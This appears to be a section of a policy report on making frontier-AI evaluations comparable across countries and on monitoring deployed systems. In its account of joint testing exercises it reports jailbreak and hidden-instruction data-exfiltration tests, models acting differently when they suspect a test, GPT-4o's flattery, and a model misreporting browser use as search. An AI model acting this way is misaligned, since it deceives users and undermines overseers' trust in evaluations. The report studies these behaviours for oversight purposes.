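Recognizing another authority's review removes duplicate work, but some of that work would have caught mistakes. Suppose that a competent review of an aircraft misses a dangerous flaw one time in ten. Three authorities reviewing it independently would all miss the flaw only one time in a thousand. If two of them instead accept the first one's conclusion, the risk stays at one in ten. Real reviews are never fully independent, because they all use the manufacturer's data, so repeating them helps less than this calculation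 suggests, but it does help.

Within days of the second crash, other countries stopped relying on the American regulator's judgement. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, while the FAA still considered it safe to fly. The EU and many others followed, and the United States grounded it on 13 March. The FAA cleared a corrected design in November 2020. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency did its own review and test flights, and approved the design ten weeks after the FAA, with added conditions. China did not approve the changes until December 2021.

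Regulators kept the system of recognition but made it less automatic. The European agency began to examine American designs more closely itself, especially new and safety-critical features. A US law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and limits how far it can delegate decisions on critical features that it has not yet reviewed.

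An agreement on frontier models would face the same risks at an earlier stage of development. Developers hold most of the evidence and run many of the tests themselves, much as Boeing did. A country that accepts a foreign result therefore needs the right to see the evidence, prompt notice when the developer changes the system, and the freedom to withdraw its acceptance without waiting for the country that ran the test. Reviewing new features more closely than familiar ones would also save less work than it does in aviation, because a new frontier model usually has abilities that no authority has examined. At least a few countries would have to keep the capacity to repeat the most important tests.

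Withdrawing acceptance is also less effective for AI than for aircraft. A state can close its airspace to an aircraft within hours, and it can order a company to stop offering a model through its servers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, people will already have copies that a regulator cannot recall, so the check before release matters most for such models.

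## Making evaluations comparable between countries

A regulator that accepts a foreign test result assumes that its own institute would have got roughly the same result from the same model. This assumption is often wrong, even when both institutes are accredited and use the same published test.

Governments work on this problem mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the network builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit of 21 May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November and was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

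The network's members adopted its present name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", and the members now describe their work as measurement science. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Chinese institutes can use the methods the network publishes but have no say in writing them.

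### What two institutes have to hold fixed

Suppose institutes in Canada and Kenya both want to know how well the same model finds security flaws in software. They need to agree on five things before they can compare their scores.

1. The ability. "Finding security flaws" could mean spotting an error in ten lines of code or breaking into a running server. The institutes need a written definition that also states what it leaves out.
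2. The questions. Both institutes should use the same questions, or draw them at random from the same collection. If one draws harder questions, its score will be lower for that reason alone.
3. The prompts and settings. These include the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples, the limit on the length of an answer, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The company that hosts the model matters too, because some hosts run compressed versions that perform worse.
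4. The effort to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. A team that spends three weeks improving its prompts will usually get a higher score than one that spends an afternoon.
5. The grading. This covers what counts as a correct answer, who or what decides, and how to combine several attempts. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, an institute that reports the average will give it 30%. An institute that lets it try ten times and counts a single success will give it about 97%.

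In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, its members' first joint guidance on these choices. It builds on a NIST draft and is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. Its most useful idea for international work is the distinction between generating outputs and grading them.

Evaluators should always apply the same criteria and use the same graders for every model. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a difference in grades comes from the models or from the graders.

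Evaluators should generate outputs in the same way for every model only when the purpose of the test requires it. A hospital that has already written its instructions may want to know which of two models follows them better, so it should give both models identical prompts. But if a government wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, evaluators should adapt the prompt to the model, because a prompt that confuses the model reveals little about what an attacker could get from it with a better one.

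If two institutes test the same model and each writes its own best prompt, the difference between their scores partly reflects the skill of the two teams. They can deal with this by also running each other's final prompts. Under the guidance, evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. These records would at least let readers in other countries see how hard each team tried.

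Elicitation can also inflate a score if an evaluator adjusts the prompt until the model does well on certain questions, then reports the score on those same questions. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends setting aside two to five questions for early experiments, using about 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run.

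### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and mainly those that measure ability with existing tests. It does not explain how to build a new test or how to interpret a result. It also leaves out:

- attempts to break through a model's safeguards
- agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser
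- expert assessment of whether a model can do specialised professional work
- how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can
- studies of how much a model helps people do something they could not do before
- open-world evaluations, an emerging kind of test

The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. But the guidance leaves out much of what worried the leaders who signed the Call for Control. A question-and-answer test of biology does not show whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon, and reveals little about whether an agent would leave its test environment. The guidance also does not help governments agree on how high a score must be to indicate danger.

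### November 2024: one model, three institutes

The members learned many of these lessons from three joint testing exercises. The models they tested are now old and their scores are only of historical interest, but the reasons the institutes disagreed still apply.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test and 94.8% in the British one, but 89.9% in Singapore's.

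The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted final answers in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

For SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the teams wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score. The score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

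| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, far more than their margins of error can explain. Those margins are about the size expected from chance variation across the test's roughly 12,000 questions, so they leave out the effect of the prompt. A government that received only the British score and its margin would have badly underestimated what the model could do with better instructions.

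The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### February 2025: ten languages

Eight countries and the EU took part in the next exercise, which Singapore led. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The full set had 699 prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all.

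Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, though, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in the best other language.

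A third model also graded the responses, so that the institutes could compare an AI judge with people. The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often missed cases where a response began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked whether a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The response explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted it because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user.

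People can also have good reasons to grade responses differently. The Canadian institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but graded the responses in the legal and cultural setting of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested misuse. A shared rubric can't remove this difficulty if one country permits what another forbids, but institutes could record what the model provided separately from whether local law allows it.

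The exercise supports only limited comparisons between languages because the institutes reported a single run for each language, most languages had few annotators, and some languages had only part of the test. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs, checks between annotators, and prompts that fit the local culture instead of literal translations.

### July 2025: agents

The members' next exercise tested agents. One part, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used two models and nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger.

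One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Agents could fail by causing harm, but on harmless requests they could also fail by refusing or, in some tasks, by using their tools incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Because the pass rate measured both safety and competence, an institute that counted only harmful actions would have reported a quite different figure. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

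Two AI judges disagreed with the human annotators more often than the judge in the language exercise had. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports an average disagreement of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Disagreement of 23% could shift a pass rate by up to 23 points if every error went the same way, or not at all if the errors cancelled out. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, so the errors did not fully cancel.

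The other part of the exercise covered hacking. British, EU and Australian teams ran two open models on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode, whose 79 puzzles proved much easier. They gave each model ten attempts per puzzle and then varied one setting at a time.

The choice of test affected the success rate most. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, although instructions had mattered a great deal in the 2024 reading test. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no further successes. UK AISI warns that this may not hold for more capable models. It recommends trying different settings on a few representative tasks before each full test, because the settings that matter may differ between models.

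Results also varied from attempt to attempt. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and the other model did so on 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The published accounts contradict each other on one result. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced the performance of "Model E" and hardly affected "Model F", but the British summary reverses the two models. Someone who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model, so institutes have good reason to publish their logs along with their conclusions.

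### Telling chance from a real difference

Suppose two institutes test the same model on separate random samples of 200 questions from one large collection. One reports 70% and the other 62%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between their scores would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is 1.7 times as large. If the institutes' methods were equivalent, chance would still produce a gap of at least 8 points about 9% of the time, so chance could explain this one.

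That does not prove the methods are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the difference could be large. If governments had agreed to consult each other once a model reached a 65% capability threshold, only one of the two results would trigger a meeting. Each institute would need about 550 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points.

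The institutes could learn more from 200 questions if both used the same ones. Suppose the model answers 118 correctly at both institutes, 22 only at the first, 6 only at the second, and 54 at neither. The scores are still 70% and 62%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.6 points because neither institute can have drawn easier questions. The gap is now about three standard errors, so chance is no longer a convincing explanation. The teams can then examine the 28 questions on which their results differ.

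By these figures, following the guidance on tuning can also make scores less precise. If an institute has only 200 questions and keeps 20–30% of them for the final run, it reports a score from 40 to 60 questions. The standard error of that single score is then 6 to 7.5 points. The network notes that the percentages are rules of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

Measurement laboratories have long faced the same problem with, for example, the amount of lead in a water sample. They send identical samples to many laboratories and divide the total variance of the results into two parts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Within-laboratory variance is what remains when one laboratory repeats its own work, and between-laboratory variance comes from differences in equipment and method. For AI institutes, the formula is

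total variance = between-institute variance + within-institute variance

Two scores are too few to reliably separate chance from differences between institutes, so suppose that eight institutes test the model on 200 questions each and report scores of 59, 60, 62, 66, 67, 70, 71 and 73%. Their average is 66% and their variance is 27.4. Chance in the choice of questions accounts for about 11.1 of that variance, and the rest estimates the variance between institutes.

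| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Within institutes | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| Between institutes | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Total | 27.4 | 5.2 |

Chance alone would produce a spread this wide among eight scores less than one time in 50, so the institutes' methods probably do differ. Dividing the variance into within-institute and between-institute parts also shows where to spend money. If every institute used ten times as many questions, the within-institute variance would fall to 1.1, but the total standard deviation would only fall from 5.2 points to 4.2. If they instead kept 200 questions and agreed on prompts, settings and grading well enough to reduce the between-institute standard deviation to 1 point, the total standard deviation would fall to 3.5 points.

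In the 2024 reading test, nearly all of the variance among the three scores was between institutes. The teams had deliberately varied their prompts, so this result overstates how much they would have disagreed by accident.

In the hacking exercise, Seah and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this approach, a hierarchical statistical model. It groups tasks within tests and jointly estimates the effects of the tested model, the temperature, the tools and other settings. Its listed variables do not include the institute that ran the test. Estimating the institute's effect would require several institutes to run the same evaluation independently, which takes more resources than dividing the work between them. Few have done so, and nobody yet has a good estimate of how much results from competent institutes normally differ on a frontier model.

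### Saturated and leaked tests

Two institutes can get nearly the same score because a test has become too easy. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models all score so near the top that it no longer separates them. In 2024 the institutes already thought GSM8K was probably saturated. It was still useful for finding faults in their software, but close agreement at 96% is little evidence that they would agree on a harder test. They need questions that a current model gets right perhaps half the time, and they need to replace them as models improve.

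If a developer's training data contained the test questions, the model may score higher than it would on unfamiliar ones. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test, so an institute that allows access may report a higher score than one that doesn't. The network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private and disabling internet access where the test doesn't need it.

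Secrecy makes it harder for others to repeat the test. The institutes published the prompts from the language exercise, so anyone can now check the work, but developers can also train on the prompts. The same trade-off would apply to the public repository that the Paris Declaration calls for. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method with some sample questions and keep a much larger reserve of similar ones for official tests. Institutes that do not want to reveal the whole reserve to each other could each draw a separate sample, though this would lead to the larger standard error calculated above.

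Institutes can also agree on the results of a test that doesn't predict anything useful. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

### Unequal access to models

The exercises of November 2024 and February 2025 used open-weight models, so every institute could in principle test the same files. Most institutes cannot download the leading closed models. One institute may get a version before release with its safeguards turned off, while another can use only the public service. If the first reports that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the second reports 20%, the model may have refused many of the second institute's requests. Both figures would be useful, but they are not comparable, because the first indicates what the model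 could do if someone got past the safeguards and the second indicates what an ordinary user can get from it.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful. For results to be comparable between countries, every participating institute would need to be able to test at least one common version of a model under the same conditions. The developer would also have to keep that version available, because an institute that starts a month later may otherwise receive an updated model.

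Cost also limits access. With the hacking exercise's settings, one run of Cybench could use up to a billion tokens for each model, and each change of settings needs another run. A small institute that can afford only one attempt per task will report a less certain score than one that can afford several. If institutes shared the logs of expensive runs, a small one could check the grading without paying to repeat the tests.

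### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when something in its instructions or surroundings suggests a test. In the agent exercise, one task required an agent to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so, but described the task as a simulation and wrote that people should use such simulations responsibly. In the English tests, annotators found at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. Unrealistic tools partly caused this. For instance, a simulated search tool for the software platform GitHub did not accept commands that the real one does.

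If one institute builds a convincing office network and another builds a crude imitation, the same model may behave differently in each, which could produce a false difference between countries. The institutes cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the effect can go in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than it would be in real use, or, as in the Social Security case, it may treat a harmful act as harmless pretence.

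Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests and report how often they appear. But the network cautions that a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and measuring this remains an open research problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. Institutes should therefore put less weight on a transcript that contains no sign the model suspected a test. They could also run the same tasks in more and less realistic settings and publish both results. This would show whether behaviour depends on the setting, though not how the model would behave outside any test.

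### Questions the members left open

At San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed on eight general principles. Evaluators should, for example, state their purpose in advance, make their work repeatable, report uncertainty and consider different languages. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions on which discussion remained open:

- Should evaluators start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm?
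- What should they put first when money, staff and time are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, including tools and safeguards, and not just models?

By the Seoul meeting of July 2026, three members had published papers on these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advised evaluators with few resources to start with the decision a test will inform, then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Singapore's paper covered whole systems and recommended realistic environments and a mix of automated and human grading. Canada argued for maximum transparency about methods, except for material such as data on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks.

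The three papers offer advice but don't settle the questions, and none is about risk models or report templates. The guidance completed that month raised the further question of whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice.

Canada's exceptions are sensible, but they can make it harder to explain why results differ. The institutes could explain their disagreement over school mathematics because they could read each other's code and the model's answers. For a test on biological weapons, those records may be too dangerous to send abroad, so institutes would need a secure way to examine them together. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, whose records are longer and whose results depend on tools and surroundings as well as on the model.

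## Evaluating systems after release

A test score describes a model as it was when tested, even if institutes in several countries agree on the score. The developer may later update the model, and users soon find uses for it that nobody tested. Post-deployment monitoring is the continued testing and observation of an AI system once people are using it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the American institute CAISI, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It reports broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few validated methods and no settled vocabulary.

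### How a test result goes out of date

The most obvious reason to evaluate AI systems after release is that developers update them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It did well in most of the company's tests but flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which OpenAI had not tested for before release. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

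A model can also become more capable without any update. A model that only writes text can describe how to break into a server, but once a customer connects it to a command line, it can attempt the break-in itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. Customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, which can weaken its safeguards even when the examples are harmless.

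*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that real medical questions often differ sharply from those in academic tests, and that doctors and patients keep adapting their prompts as they gain experience with a model.

Some risks begin before release, because AI companies use new models themselves first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts customers, who get limited, logged access, with employees, who can rewrite the model's instructions and change its tools. Employees may also use it for AI research and give it access to company secrets. Governments generally can't see this internal use, whereas American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data.

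OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and began to monitor whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access. A government that relied only on testing before public release would not have learned of this episode unless OpenAI chose to describe it.

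### Following one fault through a monitoring cycle

Suppose a Kenyan hospital summarises patient records with a Norwegian firm's software, which runs on a Californian company's model. After the Californian company updates the model, some summaries leave out patients' allergies.

Somebody first has to notice the fault. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitoring data: how many people use a model and which products contain it, what people do with each product, and what harm or near misses follow. In this case, the Californian company knows when it changed the model, the Norwegian firm knows which instructions its software sends, and only the hospital can discover that a patient received the wrong drug. None of them has all the information, and the Californian company may have promised its business customers not to read their data.

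Next, somebody has to decide whether the observation justifies a new test. Participants in the American workshops wanted a baseline for normal performance and a threshold for departures from it. If hospital staff check 400 summaries a week and 1% normally contain a serious error, they will find about four a week. If they retested the system whenever they found ten or more, they would have a false alarm only about once every two and a half years. If the update tripled the error rate, they would have about a three in four chance of finding at least ten errors in one week. Lowering the threshold to eight would raise that chance to about nine in ten, but cause two or three false alarms a year.

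Some events should prompt a new test before anyone notices a fault, such as a major update, a new tool or the discovery of a new way round the safeguards. A fixed date can ensure a review happens even if none of these occurs. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. But nobody has settled how large a change must be to require a new test. Rao and colleagues list the criteria for re-evaluation among the field's open questions, along with when developers may stop testing an old model.

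American law lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for some changes in advance. A company describes the changes it plans and how it will test each one. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Frontier AI developers could agree similar plans with a regulator, although they would find it harder to predict what an update will do.

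The result then has to reach people who can use it. The hospital would normally tell the Norwegian firm, which would tell the Californian company. A hospital in Peru that uses different software built on the same model might never hear of the fault, because no international body routinely collects such findings. The workshop participants could not say when information should pass up or down this chain, or who was responsible for correcting a fault.

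Each party can change something different. The Californian company can restore the old version, retrain the model or block certain requests. The Norwegian firm can add a separate check for allergies or switch to another model, and the hospital can go back to reading the full records. The Californian company should also add the allergy cases to its tests before the next release, or the fault may return with a later update.

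### Legal duties to monitor

The EU AI Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* contains the most detailed duty to monitor systems after release. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must write a monitoring plan. They must also systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies with the act. Where relevant, they must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement.

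The European Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, instead gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. That deadline is three months before the postponed rules apply.

Sources conflict on when the monitoring duty starts for AI built into products such as machinery. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026, while the European Parliament gives August 2028 as the date for high-risk rules on these products. The sources may differ because the monitoring duty is in a different chapter from the main requirements. In practice, a company can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

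Frontier models come under other parts of the act. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, and those that sign the voluntary Code of Practice commit to doing so partly by monitoring models after release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, access to a model or a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers matter more than the wording of the code, because a regulator that can test the current version of a model does not have to rely on the developer's account of it.

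Other jurisdictions have narrower duties:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of the most capable systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents.
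- China's rules for public generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities.

A regulator could learn quite different things under these laws. California's covers use inside companies most directly, while China's mainly covers the content a model generates for the public. None gives a country such as Kenya the right to see monitoring data on a model its hospitals use.

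### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Much of the literature on monitoring consists of proposals and surveys. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead compared forecasts of a model's behaviour with its behaviour after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

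The researchers took real conversations with an existing model, removed its last answer from each and had the new model answer instead. Another OpenAI model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. Once the new model was released, they ran the same checks on real conversations with it. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the results.

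The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

When the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would have the same fault rates as the old one. It did better than that in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. Regulators most need to know about these large changes, but nobody can be sure before release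 which categories will have them.

The simulation had a clearer advantage in realism. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of those from traditional tests. The simulation is therefore a promising way to evaluate models that behave differently when they suspect a test.

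The data has large gaps, however. The team left out business customers, software other companies had built on the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A fault in the Norwegian firm's hospital software would not have appeared in the data.

Rare failures are also hard to find this way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million messages, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Yet a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 100 such failures in that time. Developers still need targeted tests before release for failures that could help someone build a weapon.

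Institutes without access to private conversations could use public ones. OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An institute in Kenya or Canada could run this version and compare several companies' models if the developers gave it access before release.

### What published usage data can show

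Some developers also publish summaries of how people use their models. For example, Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations by subject and reports on the groups. These summaries can show which tasks are common, how use changes from month to month, and whether a known kind of misuse is growing on that company's service. They can also help an institute choose realistic test questions.

A company's usage data can't reliably show what users intended or what they did next. Two thousand conversations about malicious software may come from students, security staff and criminals, and the company cannot see whether anyone carried out an attack. Rao and colleagues cite Clio's developers, who warn that their findings may not apply to other AI systems and do not capture AI's full effects on society. If a company bans a group of criminals who then move to an open-weight model, its figures will improve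 even though the crime continues. The company also decides which figures to publish, and outsiders usually cannot check them.

### Medicines after thalidomide

Medicines regulators have pooled observations from many countries for more than fifty years. In 1957 a West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide, which many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children before most countries withdrew it, starting in late 1961. Individual doctors had often seen only a few cases, and no international system existed to pool their suspicions.

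The World Health Organization set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968 with ten countries, and more than 150 now take part. A doctor, patient or manufacturer reports a suspected side effect to a national centre, which records the medicine and the reaction in standard terms. The centre sends the report to a shared database run by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, where staff look for unusual combinations of medicine and reaction.

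Each country still decides for itself whether to change a warning, restrict a medicine or ban it. Regulators then communicate their decision and later monitor its consequences, in the process described in *From Theory to Practice* (2025), a paper on the use of AI in drug monitoring. Reports of problems can also improve the tests done before release. After an FDA database of problems with medical devices revealed failures linked to race, American health officials issued new guidance on who should take part in trials of such devices, according to *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025).

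### Computing a signal

A signal is information that suggests a possible new link between a medicine and a reaction and justifies a closer look. To find one, analysts calculate how many reports they would expect if the medicine and the reaction were unrelated. Suppose a database has one million reports, of which 2,000 mention a certain medicine and 5,000 mention liver damage. The expected number of reports that mention both is

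2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 10

If the database actually contains 30, the Uppsala centre's measure, the information component (IC), is

IC = log₂((30 + 0.5) / (10 + 0.5)) ≈ 1.5

An IC of zero means that the combination is reported as often as expected, and each additional point means roughly twice as many reports. The added halves keep very small counts from triggering alarms. With one report observed and 0.01 expected, the plain ratio is 100 and its base-2 logarithm is about 6.6, but the IC is only about 1.6.

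Analysts also calculate a 95% credibility interval, the range that probably contains the true value. For 30 reports where 10 were expected, it runs from about 1.0 to 2.0. For three reports where one was expected, it runs from about −0.8 to 2.4, even though the ratio is the same. Analysts commonly look for combinations whose whole interval is above zero, so they would examine the 30 reports and wait for more evidence on the three.

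A high IC does not prove that the medicine caused the reaction. Doctors may prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing. A newspaper article may prompt hundreds of people to report a reaction they would otherwise have ignored, and two centres may submit the same case. The calculation also compares reports only with other reports, which leave out patients who took the medicine and stayed well.

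To test whether a medicine caused an illness, researchers need to know how many people took it. In August 2010, Swedish and Finnish authorities investigated reports of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in young people who had received the influenza vaccine Pandemrix. Finnish researchers then used national records to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children. They found about nine cases a year per 100,000 among the vaccinated and 0.7 among the others, a ratio of about 13. The link became convincing only with this comparison, which also counted the children who had not fallen ill.

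### What AI monitoring lacks

Pharmacists in Nairobi and Oslo can identify the same medicine by its active ingredient, strength and batch number. AI systems have no equivalent identifiers. Two people who report a problem with "ChatGPT" may have used different models, instructions and tools, even on the same day. The hospital in the example may not even know which model its software contains. If analysts can't tell which reports concern the same product, they can't calculate an expected number for it.

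Usage counts are also scarce, so complaints about different systems are hard to compare. A chatbot with 10 complaints and 10 million users has more than three times as many complaints per user as one with 30 complaints and 100 million users. Regulators can use sales and prescriptions to estimate how many people take a medicine, but AI companies usually publish only a total number of users, which makes it hard to estimate how many ask for medical advice.

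Developers could fairly easily correct part of this by attaching a version number to each answer, requiring companies that build on a model to pass that number on, and giving regulators usage counts by broad type of task. Agreeing on what to count as one product would be harder.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) suggests organising monitoring in healthcare around abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising or translating. Traditional monitoring follows one model on one task and assumes that performance falls as the incoming data changes, which doesn't suit a model with hundreds of uses. If hospitals grouped faults by ability, they could count allergies left out of a summary together with errors in discharge letters, and would notice a common weakness sooner. But grouping might hide a fault that occurs in only one task.

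### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring works best with complete records of what people and models write, and those records may contain medical histories, business plans or confessions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists collecting, storing and transferring such data lawfully among the field's remaining challenges. Removing names does not always make the records anonymous, because the time and details of a conversation can still identify someone.

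Companies can publish totals instead, but these may not show the few conversations that matter. A company could also keep the records itself, run analyses that approved researchers send it, and return only the results. That protects users better, but the researchers have to trust that the records are complete. Public collections such as WildChat avoid the problem of access but have the larger errors that OpenAI found.

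Trade secrets are a separate obstacle. Companies worry that detailed records would reveal how a model works, who their customers are or what they could be sued for. Regulators can address part of this with confidential reporting, which the EU AI Act protects. Drug companies also have trade secrets, but they must still report suspected side effects. Most of what a regulator needs, such as error rates, version dates and usage counts, reveals little about how a company trained its model. However, confidentiality can prevent foreign institutes from reading the reports and learning from them.

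### Open-weight models

Monitoring a hosted model is useful partly because its developer can change or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model loses that option, and users can run their copies where nobody records what they do. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

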